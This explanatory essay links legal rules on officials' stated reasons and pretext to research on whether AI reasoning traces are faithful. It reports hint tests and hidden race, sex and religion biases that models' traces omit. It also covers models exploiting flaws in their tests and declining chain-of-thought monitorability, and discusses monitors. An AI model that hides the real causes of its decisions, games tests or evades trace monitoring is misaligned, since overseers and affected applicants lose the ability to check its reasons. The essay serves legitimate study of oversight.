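Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought the case should have ended once the Court found the explanation reasonable. The Act lists six grounds for setting aside a decision, and pretext isn't one of them. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision for pretext or found a case that met the *Overton Park* exception. In his view, a judge who distrusted an administration could always arrange the facts "on a corkboard" and connect them with string. He warned that opponents of any major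 policy could now allege hidden motives and demand officials' files.

Thomas accepted that a decision might fail if the stated reason played no part in it, so he and the majority disagreed mostly about the evidence. He read the approaches to the immigration agencies as a sign that citizenship data had several uses. That reading is fair, but it doesn't show that voting rights mattered to Ross before his staff proposed them as a reason.

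Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext’s Role in Administrative Law*, argues that a sufficiently reasonable justification should stand even if it masks the real one. This fits badly with the purpose of the *Chenery* rule, which is to ensure that the agency, not the court, makes the policy choice. If Ross never weighed voting rights enforcement against a less accurate count, a court that upheld his memo would approve a judgment that nobody had made.

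The practical objection is harder to answer. Exposing one pretext took a trial and thousands of internal documents, and courts can't examine every decision that closely. The majority itself said that courts should rarely review such an extensive record.

### What fixing the reasons achieves

Ross's memo complied with *Chenery* because he gave a reason when he announced the decision, and his lawyers didn't replace it afterwards. But an agency chooses when to make a decision official, so it can settle on an outcome, spend a year looking for a reason, and then record both on the same day. It can therefore comply with the rule even if the reason it gives isn't the real one.

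When an agency must stick to the reason it gave, a court can review that reason. Ross claimed that asking people directly would produce more complete data, and the justices could compare that claim with the Census Bureau's figures. The Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the question and 13.8 million with it.

Holding the government to its stated reason also helped to expose the pretext. If the government had been free to give the Court a new reason, it could have said that the data would help with immigration policy, which would have matched its early approaches to other agencies. *Chenery* limited it to the voting rights rationale, so the challengers had one claim to disprove.

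### A memo written after the announcement

A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, has tested the census ruling. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk". The statute he later relied on defines this as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced online that he was ordering the designation.

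In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the department's reasons appeared pretextual. The four-page memo giving the factual basis dates from Monday 2 March, the day before the formal designation but one business day after the announcement. Lin inferred that officials had written it to support a conclusion they had already reached. She contrasted this with a 2022 case in which an agency took six weeks to reconsider a policy that its leaders already wanted to end.

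The reasons also changed. On 17 March the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it, and a week later Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin also admitted into evidence an email from outside the official record. Michael had sent it to Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, two days after calling the company a hostile party, and wrote of a new contract, "we are very close here".

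Pretext was one of Lin's grounds. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had argued in that case too that the security rationale was a pretext. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. One judge dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

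Commentary in Just Security describes an unresolved tension between the census ruling and *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries. Challengers said that the stated security concerns hid hostility to Muslims. McPherson's *The Limits of Deference* (2026) explains that the majority accepted those concerns because some evidence supported them. McPherson warns that such deference gives agencies an incentive to cite national security, the rationale that courts are least willing to question.

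Judges have also become more willing to express disbelief. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* collects cases in which they criticized the government's conduct, including one where a judge called its reading of an injunction "contrived". The collection can't show how often judges accept equally false explanations.

Many challenges to recent decisions rely on officials' own public remarks. McPherson reports that in a January 2026 case about immigration protections for Venezuelans and Haitians, one appeals judge wrote that courts should believe decision-makers who repeatedly broadcast improper reasons. That approach works only against officials who speak publicly, since one who said nothing until the memo was ready would leave much less evidence.

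### Reasons in five minutes

Ross's staff spent months finding a reason and left documents that recorded the search, whereas a language model can write a reason in seconds. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service for appeals over unemployment benefits. The model would take the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and supply an analysis. A human referee would sign the decision or, if they disagreed, revise it, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. The department expected the system to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

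The plan makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. An hour of testimony is roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee with five minutes would have to rely on her memory of the hearing, if she had conducted it, or on the model's account. Mistakes could be hard to correct because, according to experts quoted in the press coverage, a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

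If the referee reads the draft and it persuades her, its reasons become her own, but if she signs it to clear a backlog, she is following the recommendation regardless of the reasons given. The file would look the same in both cases and would satisfy *Chenery*, since the reasons date from the decision. *Morgan* would normally stop the claimant's lawyer from asking how much of the evidence she had read.

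When reasons take little effort to draft, there is also less of the discipline that judges describe when they say that some results "won't write". Suppose that 80 of every 100 rulings a referee has in mind are sound. When she drafts by hand, she can find respectable reasons for 95 per cent of the sound rulings and 60 per cent of the unsound ones, and she drops the rest. She then issues 76 sound rulings and 12 unsound ones, so drafting has raised the sound share from 80 to 86 per cent. If a model can write respectable reasons for 99 per cent of both kinds, the share stays at 80 per cent, even though the reasons may read better.

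Having to give reasons would still impose some discipline, because the ruling would have to cite facts that the claimant could dispute, and the department couldn't change its reasons in court. A model could even help a referee who asked it for the best case on each side before deciding, but the Nevada plan, as Pasquale describes it, gives her a single recommendation.

Pasquale argues that officials should have to think about a case themselves, and finds support in Australian law. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. American law puts more weight on the explanation than on the thinking behind it. Pasquale doesn't want to require personal consideration everywhere. He would let a computer issue fishing licences,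 and he doubts that a minister must read every page of a 700-page submission, as long as the minister considers the core arguments.

Such a duty is hard to enforce. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to catch officials who rubber-stamp decisions, but doubts that auditors could define rubber-stamping or verify it. An intervention test might solve part of the problem. The agency could take some clear cases, reverse the model's recommendation, rewrite the reasons to match, and count how many of these drafts the referees sign. The agency would have to intercept the signed drafts before they reached claimants.

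### Reasons that make a decision seem fair

People affected by a decision may not notice that its reasons took no effort to write. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate official decisions in three invented cases. An asylum seeker had asked to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual nursery place, and a graduate had applied for a master's course. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reasoning, and either a human signature or a statement that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

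| Reasons given | In the nursery case | Rise in rating over no reasons, human decision | Rise in rating over no reasons, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The office followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on capacity at the chosen nurseries | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | Nurseries further away could have led to an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 |
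| Causal | The chosen nurseries had no places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The counterfactual and causal letters also stated the abstract rule. Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones overall. The gap was more than 0.47 points with no reasons, a placebo or an abstract rule, but only 0.21 with counterfactual reasons and 0.17 with causal ones. Individualized reasons therefore raised ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones. Even the placebo, which stated only that the office had followed its rules, raised ratings. In the university case, it raised ratings of human decisions about as much as individualized reasons did.

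The experiment didn't vary whether the reasons were true, and participants couldn't check, so its results concern how reasons look to readers. An agency could presumably get most of the same benefit from individualized letters that a model had made up, at least until someone found out. Participants were also judging strangers' cases, and a mother who had just lost a nursery place might be harder to satisfy.

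There is still a good case for individualized reasons, because they are easier to prove wrong. A mother told that her chosen nurseries are full can phone them and ask, but she can't do much with a letter that cites the applicable regulations.

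## Tests of whether AI reasoning traces state what drove the answer

The draft rulings in Nevada's plan would come from a *language model*, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs a large calculation over the user's prompt and everything it has written so far.

Models solve more problems if they write out steps before they answer. Developers therefore train many of them to produce a reasoning trace first, often by rewarding correct final answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. Asked for its perimeter, a model will typically write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, then add the sides and answer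 30.

Once the model has written "13", it can use that figure in every later step, much as a person uses paper for long division, so the trace can carry part of the computation. But the model can still read the prompt when it writes its answer, and it may be able to get to 30 without the steps. Training that rewards only the answer does little to make the trace an accurate account of how the model reached it.

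Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Researchers found that its internal calculation relied partly on a stored approximation, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Unlike a reasoning trace, this explanation was written after the answer, but it shows that a model's account can differ from its internal calculation. The model had probably learned from textbooks how people explain addition, and it gave that plausible account, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants had given plausible accounts.

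### The hint test

Researchers often check traces with a *hint test*, an intervention test in which they add a cue to the question. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask it again with an added line, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the answer switches to C, they infer that the hint caused the switch and check whether the trace mentions it. They repeat this over many questions to calculate a mention rate.

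Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, and the models then often picked that letter when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks, and according to Barez and colleagues, the written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. Turpin's summary, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, argues that such reasoning doesn't make a model transparent, because the process that produces the explanation is itself opaque.

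Those models predated the training that rewards reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer ones with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace was not a sign of candour. James Chua and Owain Evans got 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on their own version of the test, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same training in reasoning.

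*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. In 35,856 trials with hints, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it.

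DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, almost twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. He scored the traces in two ways, and his results show how much that standard matters. In one, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the trace *depended* on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, he counted any trace that contained certain keywords, such as "the professor said", as acknowledging the hint, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models.

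| Hint | Acknowledged, by the dependence test (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

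Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but Claude found that the answer depended on the professor's opinion in only about half of them. In many of the others, the model probably mentioned the opinion, then presented the answer as its own conclusion. Such a trace includes the right factor but misdescribes its role, so it isn't a faithful explanation, even though a keyword search would count it as one.

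People who use these models often read only the final answer. Young searched the traces and the answers separately for words from the hints, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He suggests that the models suppress what they have recognized. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. In either case, an applicant who received only the answer would learn less about what caused it than someone who could read the trace.

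A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on...* (2026), covers more recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Every Claude model tested was more faithful when it followed a wrong hint than when it followed a correct one. Twenty other models showed the same pattern, although some had few examples of correct hints. Young also reports an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

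Models probably mention a hint less often when the hinted answer is correct because they can find a proper argument for it, as in the bank and jury cases. When the answer is wrong, they have little else to cite. Young's hints were all wrong, so his rates may overstate how often models acknowledge hints in general. They may be a poor guide to a borderline loan application, where there are respectable grounds for either decision.

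Hint tests also cover only the cues that researchers thought to plant, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) planted no cues in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model argued coherently for "yes" both times. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and if a model keeps giving the same answer when the question is reversed, its arguments probably did not produce that answer.

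### Changing an applicant's race, sex or religion

The tests closest to the decisions that law regulates change an applicant's apparent identity. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With little context, the models showed almost no bias. When they added realistic details, such as Meta's description of its company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

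In one of these settings, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed. None of its traces mentioned race or sex. If the true mention rate had been 5 per cent, the chance of finding no mentions in 63 traces would have been only about 4 per cent. Some of the changes may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, but random changes would not have raised one group's interview rate by 10 points.

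The result resembles the war crimes appeal, in which no judge's reasons mentioned the defendant's character, except that here the same model decided both versions of each file. With open models, Karvonen and Marks could also find the patterns of internal activity that distinguish race and sex and set them to a neutral value, which reduced the bias to below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that those models encoded the applicants' race and sex and that this information affected their decisions.

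Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that traces leave out. Their program reads a sample of applications and proposes factors that might matter. It then rewrites each application to strengthen or remove one factor, and collects the pairs in which the decision changes. It reports a factor as a hidden bias if the factor shifts decisions significantly but the model cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the changed pairs. They used the program to test seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions.

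One of their examples resembles the bank officer's letter. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application contained a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair where it didn't mention religion, the refusal trace described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and the approval trace treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. The ratio was correct in both traces, but its importance changed, as the importance of education did for people choosing between a man and a woman for a construction job.

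Across the seven models, every hidden sex bias favoured women and every hidden racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The program also found factors that a human auditor might not have thought to test. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a software job, though the advertisement listed no language requirement, and two approved loans more often for people who wrote formally.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often. For one factor related to race, it mentioned the applicant's apparent race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it tended to note the applicant's background and call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count that as a mention, so their method would not flag a trace that named race and wrongly called it irrelevant. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because many of the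 effects they found in other models were not statistically significant in Grok.

The effects they measured are small, and a third of them have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. A language model also wrote the altered applications, and may have changed more than the intended factor. When the researchers planted biases to test the program, it caught 85 per cent of the ones they had told a model to hide and never flagged one the model stated openly. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

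Training in reasoning doesn't seem to have helped here, although it did on hint tests. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a similar model without that training. Both had the same number of hidden biases in lending, though not all the same ones. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* reports that bias in a trace is a weak indicator of bias in the answer. Across five models and 11 kinds of bias, the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6.

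### When a trace counts as faithful

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that a trace must meet to be a faithful explanation.

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is decoration.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the stated reasoning. If the prompt about the triangle includes the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies 32 without comment, the steps before it did not produce the answer.
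- *Completeness*: the trace discloses every critical cause, though not every detail of the calculation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness is better understood as part of a justification than as a condition of faithfulness, because an accurate account of bad reasoning is still accurate. Barez and colleagues concede that a faithful trace need not strictly be sound, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

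They think researchers take these conditions too lightly. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces and found that 21.7 per cent relied on the trace as an account of how the model worked, for example to diagnose its errors. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did so, as did 3 of 13 in law and finance.

Some critics reply that faithfulness is too strict a standard, since people rationalize too. Barez and colleagues answer that human reasons in important matters can be checked against documents. In principle they can, but the documents can be as hard to get as the notes in Timothy Foster's case. They also say that training can lead a model to keep its stated reasons apart from its real ones, which people aren't normally trained to do. Prosecutors who received a handout of race-neutral reasons for striking jurors may be an exception. Their best answer is that developers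 are allowed to inspect a model's internal activity for the cause of a decision, while nobody is allowed to inspect a judge's brain. We can therefore reasonably ask more of a model than of a judge, even if the tools for inspection are still crude.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, restate much of this as a question about routes. The prompt can influence the answer through the trace, or it can influence the answer directly and bypass the trace. They call a trace faithful if the information that matters takes the route through it. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they require three properties:

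| Property | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Someone who read only the trace could predict the answer |
| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | After the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction |
| Necessity | Changing C changes A | The model uses the trace |

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A trace that omits a hint that decided the answer fails on completeness, because a reader who also saw the prompt would predict the answer better than from the trace alone.

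To estimate how much information bypasses the trace, Jia and colleagues calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token t would affect the answer, a quantity they call gₜ. The share that belongs to the prompt is

direct share = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

Like the Shapley values in credit scoring, this method divides responsibility among inputs, but it needs no planted hint, so researchers can use it on any task. Jia and colleagues checked it against a hint test in which Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 per cent. Qwen had the lower direct share, as expected from its higher acknowledgement rate. A different measure, which hid the trace from the model and recorded how far the answer shifted, ranked the two models in the wrong order. This comparison is weak evidence for choosing between the measures, because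 even an uninformative measure would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

They also changed training to reinforce the direct route less. The resulting models disclosed their shortcuts in the trace more often on arithmetic problems with hints and on code repair.

Claude's loan decisions suggest a gap in this account. Suppose the sentence about religion made the model more likely to write that good credit outweighed the debts, and the approval then followed from what it had written. Someone could predict the approval from the trace alone, seeing the prompt would not improve the prediction, and changing the trace would change the decision. The trace would have all three properties without mentioning religion, because religion affected the decision only through what the model wrote. It would still fail Barez and colleagues' version of completeness, which requires a trace to disclose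 the critical causes, not merely transmit their effects. But to test for that, an auditor must think of varying religion, or a program must select it as a factor to vary.

### Tasks that need written steps

Defenders of traces reply that most of these failures occur on tasks a model could do without writing out its reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, so if a problem has many steps that each depend on the one before, the model may have to write down intermediate results before it can answer. A trace used in this way must contain some of the results the answer depends on.

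Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, asked the small model Qwen 3-4B to judge whether requests for music playlists were hateful or harmful, and inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning. They called a case hard if flawed steps made the model's judgments worse and easy if they didn't. They tracked a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes safe from unsafe requests. The inserted step shifted this pattern for many steps afterwards in hard cases, but the effect soon faded in easy cases. Some difference between the two groups was expected because they were sorted by whether errors changed the outcome, but the internal measurements show that the model had taken the flawed step into account.

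*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors into traces and finds that how much the trace affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. Model size may also matter. Barez and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that larger models' traces are less faithful, whereas *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. The second result need not conflict with Young's finding that size made no difference, because a model can follow its written steps closely and still leave a hint out of them.

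*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) accepts that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it, but also cites work showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The text written after that point does not drive the answer, even if the earlier reasoning did. Barez and colleagues point to models that did about as well after training on random or corrupted traces as after training on correct ones, which suggests that part of a trace's benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the steps.

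More importantly for the law, screening a résumé or a short loan application is an easy task by this standard. Karvonen and Marks say of their own results that a model can reach a verdict on a résumé without step-by-step reasoning and can easily compose a plausible rationalization. Even when a model needs the trace, it needs it only for intermediate results. It might have to write down an applicant's monthly repayments to work out whether she can afford a loan, but it would not have to write down that her religion made it more lenient about the result.

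Still, an incomplete trace can be useful. If a model took the applicant's income from the wrong line of a bank statement, the trace would probably show it, and she could have the error corrected. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues used traces to catch models that were exploiting flaws in their tests instead of doing the assigned work. An observer looking for misconduct needs only some sign of it in the trace, not a full account of what caused it.

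### Faithfulness and monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a given kind of behaviour by reading a trace. Unlike faithfulness, it depends on who is reading. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for either property doesn't establish the other, and they offer two case studies.

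Li, Ma and colleagues tested the model DeepSeek-14B as it analysed code for security flaws. They located a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw and neutralized it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralized random patterns. This is modest evidence that the reasoning step in the trace was connected to the answer, and they don't claim it proves that the traces are faithful.

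They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the answer and the correct solution, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with the human grades 42 per cent of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53 per cent of the time. One analysis attributed a memory error to stray null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text. The jury unanimously accepted this, but all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the error could not occur as described. The jury had everything it needed to see this, so its mistake was a failure to read the code correctly and doesn't show that the trace was unfaithful.

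The other case study is a hint test in which the hint was a professor's endorsement. A monitoring model, which also saw the correct answers, had to say whether the endorsement had swayed DeepSeek-14B, and it was right in all 22 cases. A rule that looked only at the final answer was also right every time, because the swayed answers were all wrong and the others were all right. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence that the traces were faithful, or that they were needed to detect the endorsement's influence. About 73 per cent of the traces mentioned the professor, but seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the effect failed, so nobody could check whether the endorsement had worked in the way the traces described.

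The same is true of the bias studies. Karvonen and Marks compared Claude's decisions and found that it favoured some applicants. They would have found this even without the traces. Someone who read a single trace, even carefully, would have seen a sensible assessment of a résumé.

Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about traces should attach a *licensing statement*. It names the property claimed and the material examined. It also lists each link between the model and the conclusion and labels it as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, conditionally licensed if it also rests on an assumption, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. Their example is a university that wants to know whether its tutoring assistant defers too readily to authority:

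| Link | Evidence from the hint study | Conclusion that depends on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to trace | Tested, unsupported: most traces mention the professor, but no test shows that they reflect the computation | Students may treat the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer | Not licensed |
| Trace to answer | Assumed: nobody edited the traces to see whether the answers changed | The answer is based on the stated reasoning | Conditionally licensed |
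| Trace and answer to monitor | Tested, supported: 22 out of 22 correct | The university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases | Licensed |

The result supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because the monitor had the correct answers. A university that had the correct answer to every question its students asked would have little need for a monitor. The statement is useful mainly because it makes such conditions explicit. It would also have stopped many of the papers that Barez and colleagues surveyed from presenting a readable trace as an explanation without testing it.

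Li, Ma and colleagues accept that newer models will probably be better monitors, but argue that a monitor can be right without the trace being faithful, as theirs was. A monitor better than any person would also be harder to evaluate, since agreement with human graders would no longer be strong evidence of its accuracy. Researchers could test a reported security flaw by running the supposed attack, but there is no equivalent check for discrimination in a single decision, so the auditor would again have to compare pairs of files.

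The statement also has to name the material examined, because a trace may reach an observer in different forms. Li, Ma and colleagues distinguish the model's internal activity, the raw trace, a processed version such as the developer's summary, and the explanation that users see. At each stage, hesitations and changes of mind may disappear, and the reasoning may look tidier than it was. Their experiments used raw traces from open models. Outsiders can't repeat them on many of the newest commercial models, which show only a summary of their reasoning, as the LessWrong post notes. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the reader can't tell whether the trace mentioned it.

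## What a legal duty to produce reasoning traces could require

No law required the traces studied in the experiments on hints and résumés. If a law required lenders to produce a trace for every refusal, the trace would become a statement of reasons, like a credit notice or a judgment, and lenders would have the same motives to make it presentable.

### Rules and promises so far

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mentions reasoning traces in several places. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models and singles out the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and people losing control of an AI system.

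A developer that signs the Code agrees to give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models and to their traces, "if available". It also agrees to tell the EU's AI Office about developments that affect its safety measures, and the Code lists traces becoming harder for people to read as one example. The Code mentions faithfulness mainly in optional examples, such as filtering out training data that could lead to unfaithful traces.

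The Code doesn't address the people a model makes decisions about. It doesn't entitle a refused applicant to see a trace or require a developer to show that traces are faithful. Developers must keep some documentation for five or ten years, but this covers serious incidents, evaluations and safety measures, not the traces of individual decisions. The chapter also doesn't apply to a bank that only uses someone else's model. The applicant would have to rely on the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive or Article 86 of the AI Act.

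American proposals focus on audits and public disclosure. A House bill from March 2026, H.R. 8094, would make developers of certain large models publish how they train, evaluate and monitor them, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a broader discussion draft that combines disclosure with a form of third-party audit. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that two of the draft's sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill in July.

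Three newer bills go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under such laws, traces would probably matter most when auditors ask to see them. Auditors may do so before Congress acts, because the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

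California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. Like the federal bills, it targets developers of the most advanced models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's implementation to affect AI policy elsewhere. Colorado's new law is closer to the applicant's problem, but it gives her a description of the tool's role.

In 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the ability to monitor reasoning traces may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability, according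 to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, take the Astra release as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve readable traces, since OpenAI released the model despite considerable criticism of its disclosure. They also checked what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish on five subjects: outsiders' access to traces, readability, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour a monitor catches, and how much the trace adds to monitoring actions alone. All three companies reported fully on the last subject and only partly on the other four.

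Several developers shared raw reasoning traces with the evaluation group METR in a pilot study, and Google DeepMind has said it may share them when an evaluation needs them. These arrangements are for evaluators and give a bank's customers no way to request traces.

### Keeping traces

A law that "requires reasoning traces" could require a company to keep them, show them to the person affected, show them to an auditor, or prove that they are faithful. These duties serve different purposes, and a company could comply with any of them without disclosing why it refused someone.

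Keeping traces preserves evidence created before a dispute begins. Timothy Foster won his case because prosecutors had kept notes that they never meant a judge to read, and a lender's archive might help an applicant in the same way. Storage would cost next to nothing. A lender with a million applications a year and traces of about 2,000 tokens each would need roughly 8 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. The bigger problem is that hackers could steal the archive or opposing lawyers could demand it, exposing applicants' financial details and perhaps the model's guesses about their health or families.

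The lender could comply by running the model five times on each application and keeping only the trace that reads best, unless the law covered every run. It could also switch to a model that writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra can do far more tasks without a trace than its predecessors could. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's reasoning without a trace. They expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. A lender's archive could then be complete but contain less and less of what decided each case.

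Lawmakers could require models to reason in readable text, but that might rule out cheaper designs. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) calls the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". Developers might all prefer to bear this cost, but each could fear losing business to a rival that doesn't. A voluntary agreement might be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax would probably require a law, and perhaps a treaty.

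### Showing traces to the person affected

An applicant who can read the trace can catch some mistakes, such as a misread bank statement. Whether the trace also has to be faithful depends on why she should be able to contest the decision, and faithfulness matters most if the aim is to correct errors. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, consider why people should be able to contest decisions when AI systems assist judges. On some theories of fair procedure, contesting a decision is valuable because it corrects errors; on others, it is a way of respecting the people involved, whether or not the result changes. Metikoš and Van Domselaar lean towards a theory that stresses people's relationships with institutions, partly because it directs attention to whether the right to an explanation works in practice.

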